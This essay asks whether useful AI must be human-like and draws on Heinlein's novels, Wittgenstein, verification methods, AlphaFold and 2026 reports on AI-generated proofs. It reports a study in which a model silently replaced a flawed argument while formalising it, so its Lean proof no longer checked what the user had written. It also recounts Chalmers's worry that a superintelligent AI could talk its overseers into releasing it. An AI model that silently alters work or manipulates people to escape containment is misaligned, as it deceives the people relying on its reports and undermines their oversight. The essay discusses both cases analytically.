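# Does AI that serves people have to be human-like? The argument that an intelligence we cannot communicate with is of little use

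## What is the argument, and how did Heinlein put it?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether AI has to be human-like. According to one argument, an AI has to communicate with people to be of much use to them, and communication depends on a shared way of thinking, so a useful AI has to be human-like.

Much of the argument's appeal is that each step sounds like common sense. A traveller who shares no language with the locals can get only the simplest help from them, and a mind with a very different origin would presumably be harder to deal with than any foreigner. Several pieces of the argument appear in the novels of the American science fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein (1907–1988), and the British novelist Charles Stross has written a closely related one. But "human-like", "useful" and "communicate" each have several meanings, and it is easy to accept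 the argument without noticing that a word has changed meaning from one step to the next.

### What the words mean

A machine is usable when a person can get it to do what they want and can use what it produces. A safe fails the first condition if everyone has forgotten its combination, and a medical textbook fails the second if nobody can read its script.

Communicability is the degree to which a person and a machine can pass requests, answers, reasons and corrections to each other. It can be high for one of these and low for another.

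A legible interface is a channel whose inputs and outputs people can read and act on, whatever happens inside the machine. The buttons and floor display of a lift are an example. Few passengers know how the controller decides which car to send, and they rarely need to. If communication requires only a legible interface, the argument is seriously weakened, because a machine could have one without being human-like.

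"Human-like" is the troublesome word, because a machine can resemble people in one respect and be nothing like them in another. Five respects matter here:

- *Manner* is how the machine comes across: its voice, its politeness, its small talk. A satnav that talks in a friendly voice is human-like in manner and a satnav that beeps is not, though both may compute the same route.
- *Behaviour* is what the machine does. A self-driving car that slows before a blind bend, as a careful driver would, resembles people in behaviour even if it never makes a sound.
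- *Concepts* are the categories into which the machine sorts the world. A photo program that files the same pictures under "birthday party" as its owner would has a concept in common with the owner. A program that sorts by average colour does not.
- *Reasoning process* is the route from the question to the answer. A club player and a chess program may settle on the same move, the player after looking at a few dozen positions and the program after several million.
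- *Motives* are what the machine is after, if it is after anything. A cleaner may resent having to mop the same floor twice. A robot vacuum cleaner does not.

The list leaves out bodily shape, a possible sixth entry, because the argument is about thinking, and people can communicate by telephone without seeing each other.

Communication also includes both requests and answers. A person gives the machine a request, as a passenger might tell a taxi driver "the station, by nine". Even a request that short leaves a lot out (don't run anyone over, don't take a detour to raise the fare), and the driver fills the gaps from what passengers usually want. The machine gives back an answer, like a forecaster's "rain after four". The person has to be able to read it, and it helps a good deal if they can also check it. A verifier is a person or program that can check an answer without being able to find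 it, just as anyone can try a key in a lock without knowing how to cut one.

A reason explains why, as when a garage says that the brake pads are down to two millimetres. Unlike an answer, a reason can be plausible yet have had nothing to do with the mechanic's recommendation. A faithful explanation describes the process that actually produced the answer. Finally, a correction changes what happens next time, as when a customer tells a barber "shorter at the back". It only works if the listener applies it to the right cases. A barber could understand every word and still be wrong about which future haircuts it covers.

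The five respects and four kinds of content give twenty questions of the form "must a machine resemble people in this respect to pass on this kind of content?" Some are easy. A machine doesn't need a human manner to give answers, since a printed bus timetable gives them with no manner at all. Others are hard, and the hardest may be whether a correction can spread to the right cases in a machine whose concepts differ from those of the person correcting it.

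### Heinlein's computers

In Heinlein's 1982 novel *Friday*, a character predicts that a computer that reaches human complexity will inevitably lose its mind. In the passage, as quoted in a blog post, Stablecross' *Friday*, the computer has to become self-aware, then discovers that it is not human. It loses its mind when it realizes that it never can be human and that "all it can do is sit there and take orders from humans". The novel's heroine is herself an artificial human being, whom Kirkus Reviews' *Friday*, a review of the book, describes as "a product of test-tube eugenics" with greatly enhanced intelligence and reflexes.

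Very little of this passage is about communication. The computer understands its orders well enough, but its motives are such that having to take them drives it mad. Whether a machine with human motives would put up with service is a separate question. The passage is even hard to reconcile with the conclusion that useful AI must be human-like, because if "human-like" includes having human motives, and the character is right, then every useful machine is certain to break down.

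The blogger at Stablecross, who compares the passage to the breakdown of the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, does not believe the prediction. The blogger argues that a body makes someone human only by holding a certain arrangement of wiring in the brain, which something other than a body could also hold. The blogger adds that people whose bodies fail them adapt and carry on, and that a computer that was human in the sense that counts would be no more bound to obey than a person is. The first objection is a good one, and it brings out a difference between the two arguments. The computer in *Friday* despairs of ever being human, whereas the communication argument is about being human-like, and a machine could resemble people in all five respects without having had a mother.

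The argument depends on the premise that an intelligence people cannot communicate with is useless to them. A limited search found no line in which Heinlein or one of his characters puts it that way, so the premise is best treated as a reader's reconstruction from his stories.

The best material for building the argument is in an earlier book, Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1997), a novel first published in 1966. Manuel, a freelance computer technician, lives on the Moon in 2075 under the rule of the Lunar Authority. The Authority's main computer starts with one task, the ballistics of unmanned freighters, which takes up less than one percent of its time. So the Authority keeps adding hardware and gives it telephones, air, water, sewage and payrolls to manage. By its third year the machine has, by the novel's count, more than one and a half times as many artificial neurons as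 a human brain has natural ones, and it wakes up. Manuel, who calls it Mike, describes it as a mixture of baby and wise old man, with no instincts, no human upbringing, no experience in the human sense, and more stored data than a platoon of geniuses.

The first chapter is largely about how hard it is to communicate with such a creature. The Authority's programmers type their instructions in Loglan, a constructed language based on formal logic. Manuel agrees that this is safer, because English words have several meanings and leave Mike too much room to choose among them. When Manuel asks "What do you know?", meaning roughly "any news?", Mike begins to recite the Book of Genesis. Manuel cancels that and explains at length that he wants to hear something new, that today's papers don't count, and that Mike should pick whatever he thinks would interest Manuel and otherwise do nothing. This request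 works, and Mike offers a joke.

The repaired request is more precise than the first, but it includes the clause "whatever you think would interest me." Manuel can't spell out in advance what that covers, and Mike can act on it only if he has some idea of what interests Manuel. Manuel says Loglan is fine for syllogisms and circuitry but useless for gossip. So a narrow formal language works very well for some requests and not at all for others, and which kind a person needs to make depends on the service.

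Everybody on the Moon constantly uses Mike's outputs, such as breathable air and phone connections, but hardly anybody has seen him, and only Manuel talks to him about anything besides business. Anyone who holds that a machine must think alongside people before it can be of use to them has to explain how this city can depend on a machine without knowing that it has a mind. The city is fictional, but the arrangement is plausible. It works because Mike has a legible interface, which takes in typed programs and puts out readings, payslips and connected calls.

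That arrangement is no longer enough when Mike issues a janitor a pay cheque for ten million billion dollars too much. The Authority assumes a malfunction and sends for Manuel. He locks the door, puts down his tools and chats with Mike, leaving the circuits alone. After a while he asks why Mike issued the cheque, and learns that it was a joke. He congratulates Mike, explains that this sort of joke is funny once and dull the second time, and gets him to promise not to repeat it. The repair takes ten minutes. An engineer looking for a broken part would not have found one. Manuel remarks, "Sometimes is difficult to reach meeting of minds with machines", and he credits his success as a maintenance man far more to staying friendly with Mike than to his prosthetic arm, which has manipulators as fine as a neurosurgeon's.

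This scene is the closest the book comes to the communication premise. The colony can get answers from the computer without conversation, but needs conversation when it wants a reason and a correction. However, Heinlein chose a fault that could be fixed by talking, whereas a bent pin in the cheque printer would have required Mannie's prosthetic arm.

Mike asks Manuel to define the difference between jokes that stay funny and jokes that are funny once. Manuel can't, so he offers an extensional definition, which is a definition by instances. He will say which category each joke belongs to, and with enough data Mike can make his own analysis. Mike has 11,238 jokes on file, give or take 81. He prints the first hundred for Manuel to take home and mark, with more batches to follow. This method of correction resembles training a program on labelled examples.

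Mike does need the help, because he can make up a riddle but can't tell whether it is funny. Earlier he tries out one of his own, in which a laser beam is like a goldfish because neither can whistle. He made it by analysing the 3,207 riddles in his store and using the result for what he calls random synthesis. When Manuel points out that one could probably rig a laser to whistle, Mike agrees and asks whether that means the riddle isn't funny.

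This example partly supports and partly undercuts the claim that communication requires shared concepts. Mike and Manuel begin without a common concept of the funny and communicate in order to get one. Even then, they would share it only in a limited sense. Manuel can't say what makes a joke funny either, and marking jokes could only bring them to agree on which ones are funny, though Manuel judges by laughing and Mike uses statistics. But they start with a great deal in common. They both know English and have the idea of a category, and Mike already knows that there are such things as jokes. Heinlein does not show anyone building a common concept from nothing.

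Manuel also sees the danger. Mike's next joke might be to leave the oxygen out of the air some night, or to run the sewage backwards. So Manuel proposes that Mike tell him every new joke before trying it, and that they both have to approve. He presents this as help with improving the jokes, and Mike agrees at once. The deal only requires Mike to describe each plan in words Manuel can follow, and then wait. Mike doesn't have to grasp why suffocation isn't funny, and Manuel, as the verifier, can veto a dangerous joke without a theory of humour. But the deal is vulnerable because it relies on Mike's motives. He keeps to it because he is lonely and likes the company, and Manuel has already admitted that Mike is not completely honest.

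Mike is very human-like in manner. He soon sounds as human as anybody on the Moon, and he has picked up "please" without anyone teaching him, though Manuel doubts that he means it any more than people do. His motives are close to those of a clever, neglected child, but he makes up riddles in a way that is nothing like a comedian's. His concepts are somewhere in between. In a later passage, quoted on the fan-written TV Tropes wiki page *A.I. Is a Crapshoot in Literature*, Mike reports during a bombardment that every one of his shots has hit and that he would like to do it every day. He adds that he finally has a referent for the word "orgasm", which is what happens when they all light up, so he and Manuel now share the word but very little of what they mean by it.

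Mike, the computer in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, was a departure for Heinlein. In a thread from The Heinlein Society's *Heinlein Readers Discussion Group* (2005), contributor David Wright Sr. goes through the earlier machines: a robot pilot that runs on a cam, a "very dumb" computer in *Starman Jones*, and a three-wheeled cart that shows guests to their rooms and hangs about like a bellhop. These machines do their jobs without having minds. Wright dates the change to Mike's novel, after which intelligent computers with names keep appearing. He cannot recall a single robot in human form. Heinlein's human-like machines therefore mostly resemble people in talk and temperament rather than in body.

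Minerva is the exception. According to Metavert's online profile *Robert A. Heinlein*, she begins as a sentient computer in *Time Enough for Love* (1973) and later moves her consciousness into a cloned human body. She has a mind before she has the body, so the body can't be what gives her one. She also makes it hard to read the lines in *Friday* as Heinlein's settled opinion. Nine years before one of his characters declared that a computer can never be human, he had written about a computer that becomes human.

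He also wrote about a machine that is valuable because it differs from people. In *The Number of the Beast* (1980), as TV Tropes tells it, Lazarus Long's plan fails because his ship's computer tells the truth. Long explains that the computer wasn't designed to lie, because it would be foolish to trust one's life to a ship that gives inaccurate information. Most people would have lied for a friend in that situation, so the computer is less human-like than they are, and this makes its passengers safer.

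### A mind that nobody recognises

Stross raises a different problem with communication in his novel *Rule 34* (2011). According to the summary on TV Tropes, computer scientists in the book have two major reasons for not wanting to create an AI. First, law and ethics would forbid them to make it work, switch it off or alter its program, because these would amount to slavery, murder and brainwashing. Second, they would have no way of knowing they had succeeded, because an AI would not necessarily communicate in a way that people could recognize as sapience, the kind of intelligence that makes someone a person.

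That worry is about recognizing a mind, which is a separate matter from whether the mind is useful. The first time Mike answered a question with something extra, Manuel spent an hour asking him odd questions to see whether the answers would be odd. Two out of a hundred departed from what he expected. Manuel left only partly convinced that Mike had a mind, and by the time he got home he wasn't convinced at all. It took him most of a week of further acquaintance to be sure. If Mike had never learned to chat, he would still have run the Moon's air and telephones, but nobody would have known he had a mind.

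An AI can therefore work well as a machine even if nobody recognises it as a mind. But people would lose whatever depends on knowing that a mind is there. For example, it would not occur to them to ask it why it wrote the cheque. They would also lose the moral restraint, because people who cannot recognise a mind cannot know that they have enslaved it. This makes Stross's two difficulties worse together than apart.

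People can also recognize a mind without understanding it. According to the same wiki, Peter Watts's novel *Echopraxia* has a character whose job was to shut down AI networks that had grown too clever. She quit after coming to think that they were sapient. The networks that worried her were a further class. Nobody in the story doubts that these have minds, but they are so far beyond human intelligence that their own creators cannot comprehend them.

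### The argument in numbered steps

With the terms and the stories in hand, the argument looks like this:

1. A machine that serves people must communicate with them.
2. Communication requires shared concepts and shared ways of reasoning.
3. Only a human-like mind has the concepts and ways of reasoning that people have.
4. So a useful AI must be human-like.

The argument is a valid chain of "if this, then that" steps, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one step. The slogan version is the same chain run backwards: a mind that isn't human-like doesn't think as people do, so they can't communicate with it, so it is no use to them.

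The first premise is hard to deny if communication only means exchanging requests and answers, which nearly every kitchen appliance can do. It is much easier to deny if communication also has to include reasons, because the Moon colonists relied on Mike for their air without getting any reasons from it.

The second premise reflects a real worry that a machine could receive an order word for word and still miss its meaning. TV Tropes describes a comic story by Fred Saberhagen in which a war machine has orders to destroy all life but no definition of "life". A man persuades it that life means lacking a sense of humour, so it devotes the rest of its existence to making people laugh. In *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1971) similarly supposed that the prospects of interstellar communication depend on the intellectual nature of the beings at the other end.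 The premise doesn't specify how much has to be shared, and two traders can do business with a dozen words between them. It also groups shared concepts with shared ways of reasoning, though two minds may well have one without the other, as with the man who laughs and the machine that does statistics.

The third premise introduces the word "human-like," which can stand for any of the five respects. The conclusion has to use the word in the same sense as the premise, so changing the sense changes both the conclusion and what the machine's builders would have to do.

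| "Human-like" in | What the conclusion would tell a designer to build |
|---|---|
| Manner | A machine that talks and presents itself as a person does |
| Behaviour | A machine that does what a person would do in its place |
| Concepts | A machine that sorts the world into roughly the categories people use |
| Reasoning process | A machine that gets to its answers by the steps a person would take |
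| Motives | A machine that wants the kinds of things people want |

If the word means concepts and reasoning process together, premise 3 is true by definition, and the conclusion follows if the first two premises hold. That conclusion is fairly modest, since the designer could still give the machine a beep for a voice and no feelings. If the word means manner, premise 3 is false, because a library catalogue has no manner and still sorts books under the subjects that readers look for. Premise 3 is hardly more plausible if the word means behaviour, since Lazarus Long's ship can report its position in terms he understands and still decline to lie for him.

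If "human-like" means having human motives, premise 3 becomes a large claim about minds: nothing could think in human concepts without also wanting what humans want. This might be true. The character in *Friday* seems to assume something similar, because the computer there goes straight from self-awareness to despair about its position. But neither of the first two premises supports the claim. Someone who accepts the argument about concepts and then says that an AI must have feelings like ours has switched from one sense of "human-like" to another.

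In a softer version of the argument, the more human-like a machine is, the better people can communicate with it, and the better they can communicate with it, the more useful it is. This is easier to believe but weaker than it looks, because tendencies do not chain together as "if, then" statements do. Suppose that across many machines, human-likeness correlates with communicability at 0.7, and communicability correlates with usefulness at 0.7 as well, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. Those correlations are strong, but the one between human-likeness and usefulness can still lie anywhere between 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.51, which is −0.02, and 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.51, which is 1. (The 0.51 is the square root of (1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²).) So both links can be strong even if human-likeness and usefulness are uncorrelated. This could happen if changes that make a machine easier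 to talk to also give it human failings. Mike, for example, is far better company than the ship's computer, but he might turn off the oxygen as a joke.

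## Can a machine be useful if nobody understands how it thinks?

The argument's first premise is that a machine that serves people must communicate with them. This is close to undeniable in the extreme case where nothing gets from the machine to people, because then it can't do anything for them. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point in 2010 about a safety proposal to run a very capable AI inside a simulated world, sealed so that nothing could leak out. He thought a perfect seal would be either impossible or pointless, because even watching the AI lets some information out, and an AI that has no effect on people is no use to them.

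Chalmers wanted to limit the information that leaks out, though. An AI far more intelligent than people could use a conversation to persuade them to release it, so he recommended giving early systems little information and not talking to them. The case for human-like AI, by contrast, works only if a useful machine has to communicate with people so richly that it needs human concepts.

### Twenty answers

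Suppose a chemist has a list of 1,048,576 compounds, one of which would make a good drug. A machine can identify that compound but can only answer yes or no. The chemist asks whether the compound is in the first half of the list. Either answer leaves 524,288 candidates. If each further question halves the remaining list, the twentieth answer leaves one compound. Testing all the compounds at one a day would take nearly 2,900 years. The twenty answers together carry about as much information as two and a half letters of ordinary computer text.

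The chemist learns nothing about how the machine chooses, but can still understand its answers because the chemist wrote the list it chooses from. To communicate those answers, the chemist and the machine only need to share a numbering of the list, which can be arbitrary.

But in this example, somebody had to get across to the machine what counts as a good drug, and that may take far more than twenty bits. The chemist also has no reason yet to believe the machine's answers, since twenty random answers would look just as good. The chemist can check them by making the one compound and testing it.

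### Checking without finding

The clearest example of a result that takes little computation to check is the product of two matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, is to compute each of the product's million entries separately. Each entry is found by multiplying a row of A and a column of B number by number, then adding the thousand results. The whole calculation takes about a billion multiplications and about as many additions.

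Now suppose a machine that nobody understands hands over a matrix C and a claim that C is the product of A and B. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test such a claim without redoing the multiplication:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as a column r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives Cr.
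4. Compare the two columns. If they differ anywhere, C is wrong.

Multiplying a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix by a single column takes a million multiply-adds. A round does this three times, so it takes about 3 million.

A correct C always passes, but a wrong one can slip through. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the machine's C has 51 where the 50 should be. With matrices this small there are only two coin tosses, and four ways they can fall:

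| r | A(Br) | Cr | The error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The error is in the second column of C, so the test catches it whenever the second toss gives a 1.

The same reasoning works at any size. If C is wrong, subtracting the true product from it leaves at least one nonzero entry, d, in some column j. In d's row, the difference between Cr and A(Br) is d times the j-th toss, plus a sum that depends only on the other tosses. Changing the j-th toss from 0 to 1 changes this total by d, so the total can't be zero in both cases. At least one of the two equally likely results therefore reveals the error, and a round misses a wrong answer at most half the time. The chance that twenty rounds with fresh tosses all miss it is less than one in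 a million. Those rounds take about 60 million multiply-adds, or 6 percent of the number in the ordinary multiplication.

The guarantee holds even if the machine that produced C is broken or malicious, provided that nobody tosses the coins for r until the machine has handed over C. A machine given r in advance could construct a wrong C that passes. For this task, then, a person can rely on an answer without access to the reasons for it.

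### The shapes of proteins

Most useful questions are messier than matrix multiplication. Protein structure is one of them, and a machine that nobody can follow has already changed how biologists work on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape strongly influences what the protein does in the body. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, giving positions for the atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. AlphaFold doesn't explain why the chain folds as it does, and no biologist could trace the prediction through the model's tens of millions of learned numbers.

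Biologists came to trust AlphaFold mainly because of a blind test. Every two years, entrants in a contest called CASP predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories have already worked out these shapes but not yet published them. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, on a scale where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. A track record like this is weaker than Freivalds's test. It measures how often the machine is right about proteins like the ones in the contest, but a biologist with a new protein still doesn't know whether this prediction is one of the bad ones. AlphaFold's confidence score helps, but it comes from the same system as the prediction.

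Crystallographers can check a prediction more directly. They fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record a pattern of spots. It is hard to work out the protein's shape from the spots alone, because the detector records how bright the waves are but not how they line up with each other. But a computer can routinely calculate the spots that a proposed shape would produce, so a crystallographer can start from AlphaFold's prediction, compare its calculated spots with the measured ones and adjust the model where they disagree. Most of the roughly 200 million predictions that DeepMind and its partners have published have no such data to check them against. Researchers who use those have to rely on AlphaFold's track record and its confidence scores, and then test whatever matters to them in the lab.

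AlphaFold shares concepts with its users in its inputs and outputs, because people designed it to take in a sequence of amino acids and output the positions of atoms. A defender of the argument could point to these shared concepts, but they don't require the steps in between to resemble a biologist's reasoning.

### Proofs that people can't follow

Mathematics is a harder case, because mathematicians expect a proof to give them a reason as well as an answer. The biggest trial so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The collection had 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI estimates that the average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours.

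Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check an argument step by step. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes the correspondence between logic and programming that Lean relies on. Mathematical statements correspond to types (the kinds of data a program can handle), and proofs correspond to programs. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program has the right type, which a computer can do without understanding what the theorem is about.

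People needed computers to help check proofs long before AI wrote any. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The referees at *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and could not certify the whole proof. The Indian Express recounts that Hales therefore looked for a way to have a computer check it. Hales and his referees were all human and trained in the same subject, but their shared way of thinking did not enable the referees to check the whole proof by reading it.

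Reading is also an unreliable way to check AI proofs. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a set of attempts at ten research problems from February, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company had been confident about one of the attempts but later had to accept that it was wrong.

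So it matters which of the October manuscripts have Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results do, while Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number at 300. These may well be the same count, since 300 is 42 percent of the 719 manuscripts that remain after withdrawals. The rest have only a written argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and neighbouring fields, uses a badge to mark each group that has a Lean proof and repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

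The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. One group is too few to prove much, but a formal check would catch a sign error that a tired reader might miss.

Checking a result can also take far longer than finding it, unless somebody has put it in a form that is quick to check, such as a formal proof. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to put it into Lean and verify it. For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, the model needed a few hours per result, but researchers told reporters that people might need years to validate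 the work, according to Tom's Hardware.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

A Lean proof that passes gives good grounds for believing the theorem, but not for believing the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the supposed factors give −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof, but it had silently replaced the bad factoring with the right one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean check was not evidence for the argument the user had written.

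Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found mismatches there too. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution, up to some order m, using the derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. (A first derivative measures how fast a quantity changes, and each higher order measures how fast the previous one changes.) The closest Lean theorem needs order m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a somewhat different calculation. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

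They claim only that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

Mathematicians may therefore have a correct answer but a paper that doesn't faithfully explain the proof the computer checked. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. But someone who wants to learn how to prove such things needs the paper's explanation, which nobody has verified.

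### What mathematicians want from a proof

Much of what mathematicians have said since the release is about this second kind of use. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found one of his favourite problems in the collection and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Others told reporters that the field may be unable to build on results if nobody knows how the model reached them.

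The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. It restated an old norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AI can now produce arguments that the person who prompted it cannot understand, check or take responsibility for. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that after the release, the group called publication a first step in human understanding rather than the end of it.

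All of this is compatible with machine checking. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard later in October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the construction of shared libraries. Terence Tao went further in criticizing the race for results, saying in a lecture on 9 October that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms the long-term health of mathematics, because solving problems is only a means to broader ends.

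These complaints are good evidence that mathematicians want more than answers, but weaker evidence that answers alone are useless. A mathematician can use a formally proved theorem as a step in another proof without reading the theorem's own proof, and Lean's shared library exists partly for that purpose. Some results also contain a method that people could use without understanding why it works. One manuscript claims a way to multiply matrices in which the number of operations grows as the size to the power 2.25, compared with the cube for the ordinary method. thezvi notes that nobody has yet found a case in which it would be faster in practice. If somebody did, they could check each product with Freivalds's test, even if they couldn't follow the paper.

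Whether a machine has to give reasons depends on what people want from it. A checked answer is enough if they want a theorem they can use, but if they want to understand why the theorem is true, the machine has to explain it in a way they can follow.

### Where checking runs out

A lot of useful work can't be checked directly. Suppose a city council asks a machine whether to close one of the city's two hospitals. No one can run the next twenty years both ways and compare. The machine's track record helps somewhat, but only if it includes many similar decisions with known results. Without that, the council can't tell a machine that is right for reasons nobody can follow from one that is wrong. Reasons are much more useful here than in the matrix case, because a council that can't check the conclusion may still spot a false assumption behind it. This is one motive for training models to write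 solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

OpenAI has given one example of an answer that came without a way to check it. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics, rests on sound mathematical foundations. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before its release. So far the outside world has received little more than a "yes". Many physicists had already assumed that the foundations were sound, and mathematicians, who hadn't, can do very little with the answer until they see the proof.

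A check also depends on a precise and complete request. Freivalds's test works because "C is the product of A and B" has one exact meaning, which "a good drug" lacks. The chemist might ask for a compound that binds tightly to a certain protein, and a laboratory could confirm that it does, but patients also need it to be safe with their other medicines. If the chemist forgot to ask for that, the test will probably omit it too, since the same person wrote both. The alternative is a machine that can infer what people want from an incomplete request, which requires much more than answering yes or no.

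Formal mathematics has a version of this problem even though its requests are exact. Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Someone who enters this in Lean and forgets the word "positive" has written a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A machine could refute it in one line, and Lean would rightly accept the refutation. It is worse to assume too much. If a theorem's assumptions accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so a machine can produce a flawless proof of what looks like a great result but applies to no actual case.

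Lean can't detect either mistake, because both concern what somebody meant. Bastounis and colleagues argue that there is no general solution. Translating ordinary mathematical writing faithfully requires resolving its ambiguities, which they claim is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem. But their claim is about all possible texts, and nobody needs to translate all of them. To trust a particular theorem, a mathematician has to read its formal statement and the definitions it depends on, and judge whether they match what people meant. That can be slow when the definitions are long, but it is usually much less work than following the proof.

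## Could people and a mind without human concepts understand each other?

The argument's second premise is that all communication requires shared concepts and shared ways of reasoning. For example, a mathematician who judges whether a formal statement matches what its author meant shares the author's training, language and experience of human life. Philosophers were debating this premise long before anyone could talk to a machine, so many of their examples are about lions, foreigners and visitors from other planets.

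### Does understanding need a shared life?

In the later part of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) wrote, "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." This sounds like a short version of the second premise. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, describes it as one of Wittgenstein's most quoted and least understood remarks. He cites a critic who reads it as a mistaken claim about zoology, arguing that lions do communicate and that Wittgenstein should have observed some.

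*God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (Schroeder, 2018) discusses several philosophers' readings of Wittgenstein's remark about a talking lion. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think Wittgenstein meant that a lion's natural behaviour is too far from ours for any noise it made to count as speech. On this reading, the talking lion of a fairy tale is really a human being in the shape of a lion. Hanjo Glock thinks Wittgenstein meant that if lions had a language of growls and roars, people could never learn it, because lions' way of life is so alien. Either reading would support the second premise.

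Schroeder rejects both readings. If Wittgenstein meant that lions can't talk, it was odd to say what would happen if one did, just as it would be odd to argue that time travel is impossible by claiming that a time traveller couldn't reach the 18th century. Glock's reading also conflicts with Wittgenstein's view that noises people could never learn to understand would not be a language.

Schroeder instead interprets the lion remark using the remarks around it. Shortly before it, Wittgenstein describes arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions and failing to understand the people, even after mastering their language. In one manuscript, he follows the lion remark with the thought that someone could express everything "within him" and still leave us baffled. Schroeder concludes that Wittgenstein is criticising the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is inside their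 mind. For example, a male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs his predecessor fathered. If he told us beforehand, we would understand every word but find his behaviour just as strange.

On this reading the remark does not support the second premise, because the lion has communicated his message. People still lack a further kind of understanding, and Schroeder distinguishes three senses of the word. A person can predict what someone will do, see how it serves that person's aims, or "follow" them, which means being able to imagine doing the same. In a Monty Python sketch, for example, a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever he hears the word "mattress". The customers can soon predict this perfectly, but they can't make any sense of him.

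Humour is one of Schroeder's examples of something people may fail to follow. Heinlein's Manuel might learn to predict which jokes the computer Mike will file as funny without seeing how anyone could laugh at them. Despite that gap, Mike could still promise to check his jokes with Manuel first. People who rely on a machine need to predict it, and often need to know what its actions are for. They have much less need to imagine acting the same way, just as airline passengers don't need to imagine being the autopilot.

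### Speech that nobody could translate

Schroeder's lion speaks a language that people can translate. A defender of the second premise might say that the real danger is a mind whose language people can't translate, because its concepts have no counterparts among ours. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that this supposed danger makes no sense. He starts from the common idea that people from different cultures or periods may organise experience by different systems of concepts, or "schemes". He reasons that two people share a scheme if they can translate each other's languages, so a different scheme would come with a language that nobody could translate into ours.

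Davidson believes that any evidence that we can't translate an activity is equally evidence that it isn't speech. But he doesn't want to win the argument by definition, so he looks for a way to recognize a language that doesn't depend on being able to translate it.

If a language is whatever organises the world, it needs separate things to arrange, just as organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. Someone told to organise the closet itself without touching its contents wouldn't know where to start. If we can tell that the aliens' language arranges the same things as ours, the two languages already have a lot in common, and we can translate at least some of theirs.

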